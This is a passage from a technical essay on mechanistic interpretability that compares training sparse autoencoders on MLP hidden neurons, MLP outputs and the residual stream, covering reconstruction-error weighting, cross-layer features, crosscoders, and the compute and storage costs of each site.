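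The one-layer model computes h from a vector of width 128, so the hidden vectors that occur lie on a curved surface of at most 128 dimensions inside the 512-dimensional space. A real W_out could in principle map that surface to the output without merging any two points, so it does not necessarily lose information even though m has only a quarter as many dimensions as h. It certainly reduces linear access, because a linear readout can pick out any of 512 independent directions in h but at most 128 in m. This matters because later layers start by multiplying a normalised copy of the stream by a matrix, and an SAE's encoder is also a matrix followed by a simple threshold.

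The null space also changes which mistakes count. Let ĥ be a reconstruction of h. An SAE on h minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², apart from the sparsity penalty. At the output, the same mistake has squared size

‖W_out(h − ĥ)‖² = (h − ĥ)ᵀ W_outᵀ W_out (h − ĥ)

Training on m therefore replaces the ordinary squared error in hidden space with a weighted one, and the weights come from W_outᵀ W_out. In the small example, some errors become cheaper and others dearer:

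| Error h − ĥ | Squared error at h | Squared error at m |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 |

Mistaking neuron 3 for neuron 1 adds no reconstruction loss at the output. Missing both when both are active adds twice as much loss as it does at h, because the two errors point in the same direction after W_out. In general, errors on two neurons compound when their columns of W_out are similar and cancel when the columns are opposed.

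nostalgebraist suspected that the two losses would give similar results in practice, on the guess that training tends to make neurons about equally important. The algebra only partly bears this out. Suppose every column of W_out has length 1. The eigenvalues of W_outᵀ W_out then sum to 512, so an error with no preferred direction costs the same on average at either site. But at least 384 of those eigenvalues are zero, which means the rest average at least 4. Depending on its direction, an error can cost nothing at the output or at least four times what it costs at h. An SAE's errors also do have preferred directions, because training pushes them towards wherever they are cheapest. An SAE on h, meanwhile, has to use some of its features on structure that W_out removes.

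### Moving a dictionary between the two sites

A dictionary for h becomes a dictionary for m when W_out multiplies each direction, as the previous section showed. It may not be the dictionary that training on m would have found. The new directions W_out dᵢ generally don't have length 1, and rescaling them means multiplying each activation by ‖W_out dᵢ‖. The sparsity penalty at the output would then be

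λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_out dᵢ‖

instead of λ Σᵢ fᵢ. Training on h therefore charges the full penalty for a feature that W_out almost erases, whereas at m that feature would cost almost nothing. Two separate hidden features may also land on the same output direction. This happens to the Korean and HTTP features above, which an SAE on m would merge.

An MLP output direction doesn't determine a unique hidden vector. In the small example, the output direction (1, 0) could have come from (1, 0, 0, 0), from (0, 0, 1, 0), or from any mixture (a, 0, 1 − a, 0). The pseudoinverse, a standard way to choose among these, selects the shortest one, (½, 0, ½, 0), in which the first and third neurons are both half active. If the model never processes Korean and HTTP on the same token, that hidden vector might never occur.

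Still, a feature trained on m keeps an exact connection to the neurons through its encoder. Let pᵢ be the row of the encoder that computes feature i. Before the threshold, the feature's score is pᵢ · m plus a constant, and up to another constant this is

pᵢ · (W_out h) = (W_outᵀ pᵢ) · h

The score is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, where neuron j's weight is the dot product of pᵢ with column j of W_out, so a researcher can calculate how much each neuron contributed to the score on a given token. In the example, a feature with pᵢ = (1, 0) gives the neurons weights (1, 0, 1, 0). Neuron 1 contributes the whole score on a Korean passage, and neuron 3 does on an HTTP request. The SAE has merged the two cases, but a researcher can still tell them apart by checking which neuron contributed.

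### What one layer writes

The MLP output is most useful for seeing what a particular MLP contributed. Suppose one MLP adds 3 units along some direction and a later MLP adds 2 units the opposite way. The residual stream after both contains 1 unit, and an SAE trained there cannot show where it came from. SAEs trained on the two MLP outputs can show both contributions, even though they mostly cancel.

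These contributions also add up exactly. If bₖ is the decoder bias of the SAE on MLP k, and εₖ is what that SAE fails to reconstruct, then the stream after N blocks is

r⁽ᴺ⁾ = r⁽⁰⁾ + Σₖ a⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σₖ (bₖ + Σᵢ fₖᵢ dₖᵢ + εₖ)

where r⁽⁰⁾ is the token's embedding. The sum is exact only if it includes the errors εₖ, and in a model like Gemma 2 only if the SAEs use the normalised vector that the block adds to the stream. The errors can be important: when Arora and colleagues look for the units behind a model's behaviour, they allow an SAE's error to be one of those units. Residual-stream dictionaries from different layers don't add up in this way, because each stream vector already contains the earlier ones. Hidden-neuron dictionaries do once W_out has multiplied their directions. The advantage of training on m is that it makes the errors in this sum small directly. With an SAE on h, those errors are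 W_out(h − ĥ), whose size the training did not control.

An SAE on m also gives each feature a direct effect on the logits, through the logit weights U L P dᵢ. In a deep model, every later block can also respond to what the feature added.

To see how much that can matter, let Jₖ be the matrix that describes how block k's contribution changes in response to a small change in the stream that enters it. Ignoring other token positions, a small amount of feature i written in block l changes the final stream in proportion to

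(I + J_N) ⋯ (I + J_{l+1}) dᵢ = dᵢ + Σₖ Jₖ dᵢ + …

The logit weights use only the first term, dᵢ, which reaches the final residual stream unchanged. Each later block doubles the number of terms in the full product, so ten later blocks give 1,024 terms. These terms can be large and can differ in sign. For example, a feature might raise a token's logit by 2 directly but cause later layers to lower it by 1.5. The formula also leaves out any change that attention carries to later tokens.

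A researcher can measure the total effect by removing the feature from m, though this takes a separate run for each feature. nostalgebraist recognised that reading features as logit directions must fail somewhere in a deep network. One possibility was to train an SAE that separates features with direct effects from those that act through later layers, but nostalgebraist wasn't sure this would be desirable.

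### Replies

However, the distinctions that W_out removes may be needed to explain how the layer computes its output. The feature that fires on Korean and HTTP describes one effect, but two neurons produce it, each with its own row of W_in. Predicting what the layer will do on unfamiliar text requires both rows. The distinction also matters for editing, because setting neuron 1 to zero removes only the response to Korean, while switching off the merged output feature removes the response to HTTP as well.

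Further training can also make a distinction present only in the hidden neurons appear in the output. nostalgebraist acknowledged that details with no effect on the network's current function still affect how it learns. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to m, the gradient with respect to h is W_outᵀ g. Neurons 1 and 3 in the example therefore receive the same gradient on any token. But a ReLU passes that gradient back to a neuron's input weights only where the neuron is active, so Korean text adjusts neuron 1 and HTTP requests adjust neuron 3. W_out changes too. Someone studying how a model learned a behaviour, or how fine-tuning might alter it, therefore has a reason to look at h.

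Training on m also weakens the logit-weight check a little, because m already depends on W_out. If the SAE were trained on the logit updates, its training data would depend on the unembedding as well, and sensible logit weights would be much weaker evidence that its features reflect the model.

Another objection is that m has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues tested how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for small sets of units that account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times as many raw coordinates of the MLP outputs as hidden neurons, and they suggest that the hidden neurons' privileged basis explains the difference. The most influential output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the most influential hidden neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

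This is a strong reason not to interpret the coordinates of m one at a time, but a weak reason not to train an SAE there, because the SAE's loss doesn't depend on the basis. In the same experiments, SAE features gave far smaller sets than the raw output coordinates. These sets were even somewhat smaller than those of hidden neurons under the first method Arora and colleagues used to rank the units, though the gap closed when they changed the method. In practice, hidden neurons can be useful without an SAE, whereas someone working with m has to learn a basis first.

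The last objection turns nostalgebraist's reasoning on m itself. If the SAE's loss should ignore whatever has no effect downstream, squared error on m is also the wrong measure. In the one-layer model, an error ε in the output changes the logits by approximately U L P ε, whose squared length is

εᵀ G ε, where G = (U L P)ᵀ (U L P)

This reweights errors in m just as W_outᵀ W_out reweights errors in h. nostalgebraist considered training on logit updates but thought the size of the vocabulary might make it too computationally demanding. With the linear approximation, it need not be, because G is only a 128 × 128 matrix in this model. One could calculate G once and never compute a vocabulary-length vector during training.

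Squared error on the logits has its own problems. It penalises a uniform shift of the logits, which has no effect on the predictions. It also penalises an error of 2 equally on every token. That error is harmless on a token whose logit is 20 below the leading ones, but on one of two equally likely tokens it moves their probabilities from 50% each to 88% and 12%. In a deep model, G also leaves out every effect that passes through later layers.

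This gap between what an SAE minimises and what researchers want from it exists at all three sites. In *Update on how we train SAEs*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues describe changes to Anthropic's training method since the one-layer study. They acknowledge that they worked only on lowering the SAE's loss, even though this loss isn't what they ultimately care about.

The premise that the rest of the network receives m also has a problem, because later layers in a standard block receive r_mid + m, after normalisation. If the MLP adds (1, 0) to a stream that already contains (−1, 0), the sum is zero and later layers receive nothing in that direction, yet an SAE on m would still show an active feature. The right vector for studying what the layer contributed is still m. But anyone who rejects h because later layers never receive it should, by the same reasoning, prefer the whole residual stream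 to m. nostalgebraist's comment listed the stream as another target that seemed more intuitive than the hidden neurons.

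## The case for the residual stream

Later blocks receive the results of earlier blocks only through the residual stream. Replacing the stream after block n at every token position loses anything the first n blocks computed that the replacement doesn't contain. Replacing one MLP's hidden neurons or output loses less, because r_mid carries everything else past that MLP unchanged. So the stream is a natural place to look for what a model has computed about a token by a given depth.

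### Pythia's residual stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are 512 and 1,024 dimensions wide. They pointed out that there is little reason to expect features to line up with the stream's coordinates.

Their results fit this. The coordinates of Pythia's residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions. The coordinate that best represented apostrophes did so only at high values, while lower values corresponded to other things. An SAE feature from the same stream fired mostly on apostrophes and more weakly on other punctuation. Removing the feature mainly lowered the logit of "s", the token that usually follows an apostrophe in English.

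Cunningham and colleagues compared many features at once with the same kind of automated score that Bricken and colleagues used in their shuffled-weights control. GPT-4 explained each feature from five text fragments that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, half of them random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

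One study scored 150 SAE features from a dictionary with twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. It also scored 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the stream's coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance) and independent component analysis (which finds directions whose activations are as independent as possible). The SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they only matched independent component analysis, and in layer 5, the last, they were barely ahead of the alternatives.

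Individual scores were often modest, so "far higher" is relative. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.57 was supposed to detect the number 5, and the one that scored −0.11 was supposed to detect "actions performed by a subject or object".

The weak results in late layers may partly reflect the scoring method, which showed GPT-4 only the text that activated each feature. Late features are often easiest to explain by the tokens they promote. For example, one layer 5 feature fires inside parentheses and promotes various forms of closing parenthesis. A description based only on the activating text could easily miss that effect.

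The dictionaries also lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47. The researchers chose the residual stream partly because their training method worked less reliably on MLP layers.

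### Two layers, one feature

Anthropic moved to the residual stream when it applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model at the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the stream is narrower than the MLP layer, so an SAE trained on it takes less compute to train and run. Using the stream should also, in theory, reduce a problem they call cross-layer superposition.

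The first reason favours the residual stream over the hidden neurons, but not over the MLP output, which has the same width as the stream. Only the second reason distinguishes the stream from the MLP output.

Cross-layer superposition means that several layers represent a feature jointly. Suppose the stream has two coordinates reserved for two features, one for French text and one for legal text, and both start at zero. The MLPs in layers 5 and 6 then write the following:

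| Text | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 writes | Stream after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, not legal | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | (1, 0) |
| Legal, not French | (½, ½) | (−½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| French and legal | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

On French text that isn't legal, each layer writes half of the French feature, and their contributions along the legal coordinate cancel. An SAE on layer 5's output cannot distinguish French from legal text, because layer 5 writes the same vector for both. An SAE on layer 6's output can, but layer 6 writes nothing on a French legal contract. Training on the hidden neurons may not help either, since layer 5 could produce its output with one neuron that fires on both kinds of text. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 6 can simply use one direction for each feature.

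The same SAE placed one layer earlier would receive only layer 5's half, which merges the two features. So using the stream solves the problem only after every layer involved has written to it. If a feature were spread over layers 5 to 20, an SAE reading the stream after layer 12 would miss the parts written by layers 13 to 20.

The comment thread *Toy example of what I would consider pretty clear-cut cross-layer superposition* gives a more extreme construction. It starts from a known way to compute the logical AND of every pair among d sparse inputs with only d neurons, so 100 neurons can handle all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. It then assigns each neuron to a random layer of a deeper network. This doesn't change the result, because the inputs and the answers occupy separate parts of the residual stream and no MLP reads what another has written. Any single layer holds an arbitrary fraction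 of one computation, and the complete answers appear only in the stream after the last of these layers.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that two successive layers are almost parallel branches, because both add to the same residual stream. The only difference is that the later layer can also read what the earlier one wrote. A model with more layers than a computation has steps can therefore spread one step across several layers.

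Lindsey and colleagues also looked for signs of cross-layer superposition in an 18-layer model and found many features that build up gradually over several layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so would one layer creating a feature and the next amplifying it. They say that telling these apart would take further work, ideally tracing the circuits involved. Templeton and colleagues' second reason is therefore plausible, and the toy constructions show that it is coherent, but we don't yet know how much of a real model's computation works this way.

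### Choosing a depth

Someone who trains on the residual stream still has to pick a layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they thought it was likely to contain interesting, abstract features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose later layers, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and smaller models with the same design, and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small (layer 8, counting from zero). They wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not one so late that it was already specialised for predicting the next token.

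The Pythia results are weak evidence against using a late layer in GPT-4. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, which is also about five-sixths of the way through the model, SAE features were no easier to interpret than independent components. But Pythia-70M has only six layers, and the score was poorly suited to features that are best understood by their effects.

Gao and colleagues also show how misleading loss recovered can be at this site. When they replaced GPT-4's residual stream with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the model's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

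The size of the damage depends on the site as well as the SAE. If an SAE on one MLP's output misses something, later layers may still find it elsewhere in the stream, but they cannot recover what an SAE on the stream itself misses. An error in the stream is therefore a more complete record of what the dictionary lacks, and it also does more damage.

### Detecting what a model represents

The residual stream is best suited to testing whether the model represents something by a given layer. For example, if a passage introduces the Golden Gate Bridge and later refers to it as "it", attention may copy information about the bridge to the position of "it", and the next MLP may add nothing about the bridge. An SAE on that MLP's output could then have no active bridge feature, even though the model represents the bridge at that position. An SAE on the residual stream receives the information whether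 attention or an MLP put it there.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, yet they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that fires on pictures of the bridge as well as on mentions of it in several languages. They also found a feature for transport infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

To check how specific such features are, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features matched a description. Where the features fired strongly, the text always matched closely. Weak activations of the bridge feature included other bridges and monuments. These ratings measure false alarms, at least for strong activations, but not misses, since a feature could be rated highly while failing to fire on half of all mentions of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had also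 picked the four features for their straightforward interpretations.

Gao and colleagues instead started from the concepts, assembling 61 yes-or-no classification tasks that covered properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to one SAE feature at a time and kept the best result. In GPT-2 small, the best SAE feature did substantially better than the best single coordinate of the residual stream. They acknowledge that the test depends on assumptions about which concepts a model should have. The comparison is also lenient because single coordinates were not expected to mean much. A classifier using every coordinate at once would be a harder baseline to beat.

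These SAEs are far from complete inventories of the model's features. The three trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They used fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the stream. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. An active residual-stream feature for X is decent evidence that the model represents X, but the absence of such a feature from the dictionary is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

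### How long features stay in the stream

Blocks add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so one might expect a feature written to it to remain for the rest of the network. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training a single SAE on the streams from every layer. The SAE is an ordinary one whose training data include each token once for every layer, so all layers share a dictionary and a researcher can follow one feature through the model. Training it takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer.

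Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, though that layer could differ between tokens. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

They measured this with the variance of the layers at which a feature fires, weighting each layer by the strength of the activation. In a model with layers 1 to 6, suppose a feature fires at layer 2 on one token and equally strongly at layer 5 on another. The variance is 0 for each token alone and 2.25 over both tokens. A feature that fires equally at layers 2 to 6 on every token would have a variance of 2 for each token alone and over all tokens. Comparing the single-token variance with the variance over all tokens therefore distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that fire at different layers on different tokens.

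In autoencoders trained on the Pythia models, with 64 times as many features as stream dimensions and 32 active per vector, the typical feature was widely spread over ten million pooled tokens. Its variance was between 54% and 88% of the variance over all features together. For a single token, the variance fell to between about 1% and 10% of that feature's pooled value. Most features were much more like the first example than the second.

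A concept can persist across layers even when a given SAE feature for it is active at only one. The shared dictionary gives each feature the same direction at every layer, so if block 4 slightly rotates the French direction, a different feature may activate instead at layer 5 even though the model still represents French. The dense residual stream vectors changed fairly little between neighbouring layers, and less in larger models.

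Lindsey and colleagues allowed for such rotation. Their crosscoder reads the stream at every layer of the 18-layer model and computes one activation per feature, but it has a separate decoder direction for each layer. They treat a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes. By this definition, features persist across more layers. Most are strongest at one layer and fade on either side, often gradually, and many remain substantial across most of the model. Their directions are much more stable than expected by chance but still drift considerably, including at layers where the feature is strong.

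The results of the two methods depend partly on how each defines a feature. A crosscoder feature has one activation for all layers, so it cannot switch off halfway through the model on one token and stay on for another. A multi-layer SAE feature can, but the SAE may also split a drifting feature into several. Lawson and colleagues tried to remove the drift with a tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's stream to the coordinates of the last layer. Features then spread over somewhat more layers for single tokens, but the pooled figure fell to between 37% and 41%, and the overall pattern changed little. Drift that such a map can undo therefore does not fully explain the results.

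### Who wrote the feature?

A simple calculation partly answers the objection that an SAE on the stream cannot show which MLP wrote a feature. The encoder row p, which linked an MLP-output feature to individual neurons, can also divide a stream feature's score among the model's components. After block n, the score is, up to a constant,

p · r⁽ⁿ⁾ = p · r⁽⁰⁾ + Σₖ p · a⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σₖ p · m⁽ᵏ⁾

where the sums run over the first n blocks. Each term gives the contribution of one component on that token. In the example with French and legal text, take p = (1, 0), which reads off the French coordinate. On a French text that isn't legal, layers 5 and 6 contribute ½ each. On a French legal contract, layer 5 contributes 1 and layer 6 contributes 0. The question of which layer writes the French feature has no single answer, and an SAE on one layer's output would have hidden that.

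The calculation shows which components wrote along a direction, but not which computed the feature, since an MLP might only copy a feature from one direction to another. Lindsey and colleagues addressed this with a crosscoder that reads the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three fairly distinct groups: some appeared only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. Those that appeared only in the output are candidates for what the MLP newly computed. One of them fires on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are features for particular words of that kind.

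Features in the shared group often pointed in rather different directions before and after the MLP, which suggests that MLPs relay many features along new directions without changing them much. A researcher who relied on the sum above would count those features as written by the MLP too. The crosscoder gives a better answer but requires another training run, and Lindsey and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

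Another problem with training separate SAEs at every layer is that they keep finding the same features. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, features 1 and 2 are present in five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. A diagram of how those 13 features cause one another would mostly show features causing copies of themselves. In Pythia, Cunningham and colleagues found that features in successive layers often had similar meanings and directions.

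Copies of a feature at different layers hardly matter for detection, since one SAE at one depth is enough. For following a feature through the model, a crosscoder removes many of the copies, and it achieved a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. However, it needed about twice the compute to reach a given loss at large budgets, so it makes sense only when the shared features are worth the extra compute.

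The residual stream, like the MLP output, has no privileged basis. This doesn't hinder training, but it leaves researchers without neurons to compare the features against. They can instead test whether the model responds more to changes along SAE directions than along others. In an experiment from Anthropic's 2024 research notes, Jack Lindsey trained an SAE on the stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. He set individual feature activations to zero or doubled them, and compared the increase in loss with the effect of other, similar changes to the stream.

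The features mattered significantly more than chance would predict. Random directions are a weak comparison, since many of them may be ones along which the stream hardly varies and which have little effect on the model, so Lindsey also added stricter controls. He calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that the SAE had found directions the model uses. That is the most one can ask of an SAE trained on the residual stream, because the architecture doesn't single out any directions there.

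### Diffusion language models

The residual stream is still a standard choice in 2026, and researchers have also used it for diffusion language models. These models start with a sequence in which many tokens are masked and fill in the blanks over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary models for comparison, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained every SAE on the residual stream, at six depths per model, with about 16,000 features in each SAE. They also define an SAE's input as a residual-stream vector when they introduce the method.

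With these models, researchers must also choose which tokens to train the SAE on. Wang and colleagues trained one kind of SAE on masked positions and another on unmasked positions. The embedding at a masked position is the same whatever the missing word is, so any information about that word in the residual stream must have come from other positions through attention. The MLPs can then build on that information, but an SAE trained on one MLP's output would capture only what that MLP added. A researcher who wants to know what the model predicts at a masked position therefore has good reason to train the SAE on the residual stream.

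In early layers of Dream, replacing the residual stream with a very sparse SAE reconstruction sometimes lowered the loss on masked tokens. In Qwen, an ordinary language model, this effect was absent or much weaker, and inserting an SAE generally raised the loss. A perfect reconstruction would have left the loss unchanged, so the SAE in Dream must have altered something the model uses. A low loss after the replacement therefore doesn't prove that the reconstruction is faithful.

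One study is not enough to establish what most researchers do, and some still use the other sites, as in Google's Gemma 3 suite and the work of Arora and colleagues. The aims of *DLM-Scope* help explain its choice of the residual stream. It set out to find interpretable features, follow them across denoising steps and use them to steer the output, none of which requires knowing which MLP wrote a feature.

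## How vector width changes the size and cost of the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues said they used the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer, so an SAE trained on it needs less compute. The saving can be fourfold if the two SAEs have the same number of features, or sixteenfold if they have the same expansion factor.

### Counting weights

An SAE with F features, trained on vectors of width n, has an F × n encoder matrix and an n × F decoder matrix. Together they contain 2nF weights, and the biases add only about n + F parameters. The 4,096-feature dictionary for the one-layer model therefore has 2 × 512 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million, weights, compared with 131,072 in the MLP it describes. A dictionary of the same size on that MLP's output would need about 1 million weights.

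Bricken and colleagues applied this arithmetic to a larger, hypothetical MLP with 10,000 hidden neurons. With an expansion factor of 100, the SAE would have a million features and about 20 billion weights. They warned that training this SAE might take more compute than training the original model.

Suppose that model's residual stream is a quarter as wide as its 10,000-neuron MLP, as in the paper's own model. A dictionary of a million features trained on the 2,500-dimensional residual stream or MLP output then needs 5 billion weights. With an expansion factor of 100, the dictionary has only 250,000 features and needs 1.25 billion weights.

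Part of their worry is about the amount of training data. Many features are probably rare, so the SAE might need a large share of the text that the model was trained on. Choosing a narrower site wouldn't reduce this need, because a feature for a phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens is just as rare there.

Training compute is also proportional to nF. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight and the backward pass about four more, so training takes roughly 12nF operations per token. Software can reduce this by skipping the decoder columns of inactive features, but a standard encoder still needs 2nF operations to score every feature. Anthropic states in its research notes that compute grows with the number of features times the number of training steps when the input dimension is fixed. If moving to another site changes the input dimension, the product must include n as well.

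### Expansion factors in Llama

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It describes its dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 features as 8× and 32× the model's "hidden size", which here means d_model (4,096), not the number of hidden neurons.

All three of their sites have the same width, so equal expansion factors also mean equal numbers of features and weights. A comparison between the MLP output and the residual stream needs no adjustment for size. The hidden neurons, which they did not use, have width 14,336, and there the same labels would mean something else:

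| What stays equal | Features at output or stream | Weights | Features at hidden neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 32,768 (8×) | 268 million | 32,768 (2.3×) | 940 million |
| Expansion factor | 32,768 (8×) | 268 million | 114,688 (8×) | 3.3 billion |
| Number of weights | 32,768 (8×) | 268 million | 9,362 (0.65×) | 268 million |

With the expansion factor fixed, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so the hidden-neuron SAE has about 12 times as many weights. A paper that reports "8×" at both sites is comparing dictionaries of very different sizes. Within one site, the expansion factor still shows whether the dictionary has more features than the vector has dimensions. In the last row of the table, the SAE has fewer features than the MLP has neurons, so its expansion factor is below 1.

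Memory can matter more than compute. For each weight, training with the Adam optimiser stores the weight, its gradient and two running averages, which take 16 bytes in total at four bytes per number. The SAE with 268 million weights therefore needs about 4 GB, the one with 940 million needs 15 GB, and the one with 3.3 billion needs 53 GB. Llama takes another 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so the largest SAE and the model together only just fit on an 80 GB processor.

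### Storing the vectors

Storage depends on the width and the number of tokens, and the size of the dictionary makes no difference. At two bytes per number, 8 billion vectors take up:

| Vector | Width | Bytes per token | 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, output or stream | 128 | 256 | 2 TB |
| One-layer model, hidden neurons | 512 | 1,024 | 8 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, output or stream | 4,096 | 8,192 | 66 TB |
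| Llama 3.1 8B, hidden neurons | 14,336 | 28,672 | 229 TB |

The text takes only about two bytes per token to store. Lieberum and colleagues stored their vectors at four bytes per number, and 8 billion vectors from a single site and layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB. All the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models together took about 17 PiB. They still found storage worthwhile because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings, and they estimated that keeping the vectors for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

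He et al. had less infrastructure. They generated vectors as needed during training, which let them train on an 8-billion-parameter model with one A100. However, training a second dictionary at the same site may require generating the same vectors again.

Generating vectors this way reduces the relative difference in total compute between the hidden neurons and the residual stream, because the model has to run for either site. Running the first half of Llama takes roughly 7 billion operations per token. Training an SAE with 32,768 features adds 1.6 billion at the residual stream or 5.6 billion at the hidden neurons, so the total is about 50% higher at the hidden neurons, although the SAE alone takes 3.5 times as much compute there. With 131,072 features, the SAE accounts for more of the work, and the total at the hidden neurons is slightly more than double that at the residual stream.

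Wider vectors hardly change the disk speed that training needs if the number of features and the hardware stay the same. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second to keep one SAE on Gemma 2 9B supplied. Vectors 3.5 times as wide contain 3.5 times as many bytes, but the SAE also takes about 3.5 times as long to process each one, so the run lasts longer.

Researchers could also avoid most of the extra storage, though the extra weights in the SAE are much harder to avoid. The hidden activations h are a fixed function of the MLP's input, which has width 4,096 in Llama, so researchers could store that input and calculate h during training. For Llama's gated MLP, this takes two matrix multiplications, or about 235 million operations per token, which is about 4% of the computation needed to train the 32,768-feature SAE.

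### What to hold equal

Using the same expansion factor at both sites favours the hidden-neuron SAE, which then gets 3.5 times as many features in Llama. A larger dictionary makes it easier to achieve a low reconstruction error, even if the number of features active on each token stays the same. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors between dictionaries of different sizes. If an SAE uses 50 features per token, specifying which 50 takes about 50 more bits each time the dictionary doubles. The hidden-neuron SAE's choice of features can therefore carry about 90 more bits of information per token, not counting the activation values.

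Giving each SAE the same number of features removes that advantage and leaves researchers with equally many features to interpret at each site. The hidden-neuron SAE still has 3.5 times as many weights and uses 3.5 times as much compute as the SAEs at the other two sites, though it also has a longer vector to reconstruct.

With equal compute, SAEs at the narrower sites can have more features or train on more tokens. To stay within the same compute budget, the hidden-neuron SAE could keep its 32,768 features and train on 2.3 billion tokens instead of 8 billion, or it could train on all 8 billion with 9,362 features. A compromise between the two is probably better. Templeton and colleagues found that, as the budget grows, the best number of features rises somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. If the two rose at the same rate, the hidden-neuron SAE would have about 17,500 features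 and train on 4.3 billion tokens. Comparing sites at equal compute is useful for deciding how to spend a budget, but it is weaker evidence about which site has the more interpretable features, since a poor result at the hidden neurons might only mean that the dictionary was too small.

The SAEs in any of these comparisons need to have similar L0, and using the same sparsity penalty doesn't ensure that. In Anthropic's research notes, SAEs with 131,072 features and the same penalty had an L0 of 70 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model and 33 on the model's residual stream. The MLP SAE had lower normalised error, 0.13 against 0.16, but used about twice as many features per token. With a stronger penalty, the MLP SAE's L0 fell to 26 and its error rose to 0.18, above the residual stream SAE's 0.16.

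Even comparisons at matched L0 need some care, because a small gap in L0 between two sites may come from how long each SAE trained. The notes describe cases in which training twice as long with half the features lowered L0 by 30% but changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%.

In very small models, comparing sites at equal L0 can also unfairly favor the narrow ones. The one-layer model's residual stream has only 128 dimensions, so an SAE that uses 100 features to reconstruct a vector there has hardly simplified it. The same L0 is a meaningful constraint on the hidden layer, which has 512 neurons.

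When comparing interpretability across sites, it seems best to use dictionaries with the same number of features and a similar L0, and to report the compute used for each. Training several dictionary sizes at each site and comparing the curves would be better still, because a single pair of dictionaries can't show whether one site would have caught up if its dictionary were larger.

### Do wider sites need more features?

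The expansion factor would be a fair basis for comparison if describing the hidden neurons as well as the MLP output took 3.5 times as many features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues raised the related question of whether the ideal expansion factor stays constant as models grow.

Gao and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence, all of it from the residual stream. For SAEs on GPT-4, they fitted the error (the fraction of variance unexplained) as a function of the number of features F and the number k active on each token:

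error ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln F − 0.042 ln k ln F) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term, about 0.20 for k = 32, is the error that remains however many features one adds. The formula gives a total error of 0.47 with 32,768 features and 0.42 with 131,072, so quadrupling the dictionary reduces the error only modestly. The formula describes one site in one model and doesn't include the width of the vector.

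"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports that larger language models need more features to reach the same error when k is fixed. This could be because larger models usually have wider residual streams, but they also know more and might need more features for that reason alone. The hidden neurons and the output of one MLP belong to the same model and come from the same text, so the finding doesn't tell us how the sizes of their dictionaries should compare.

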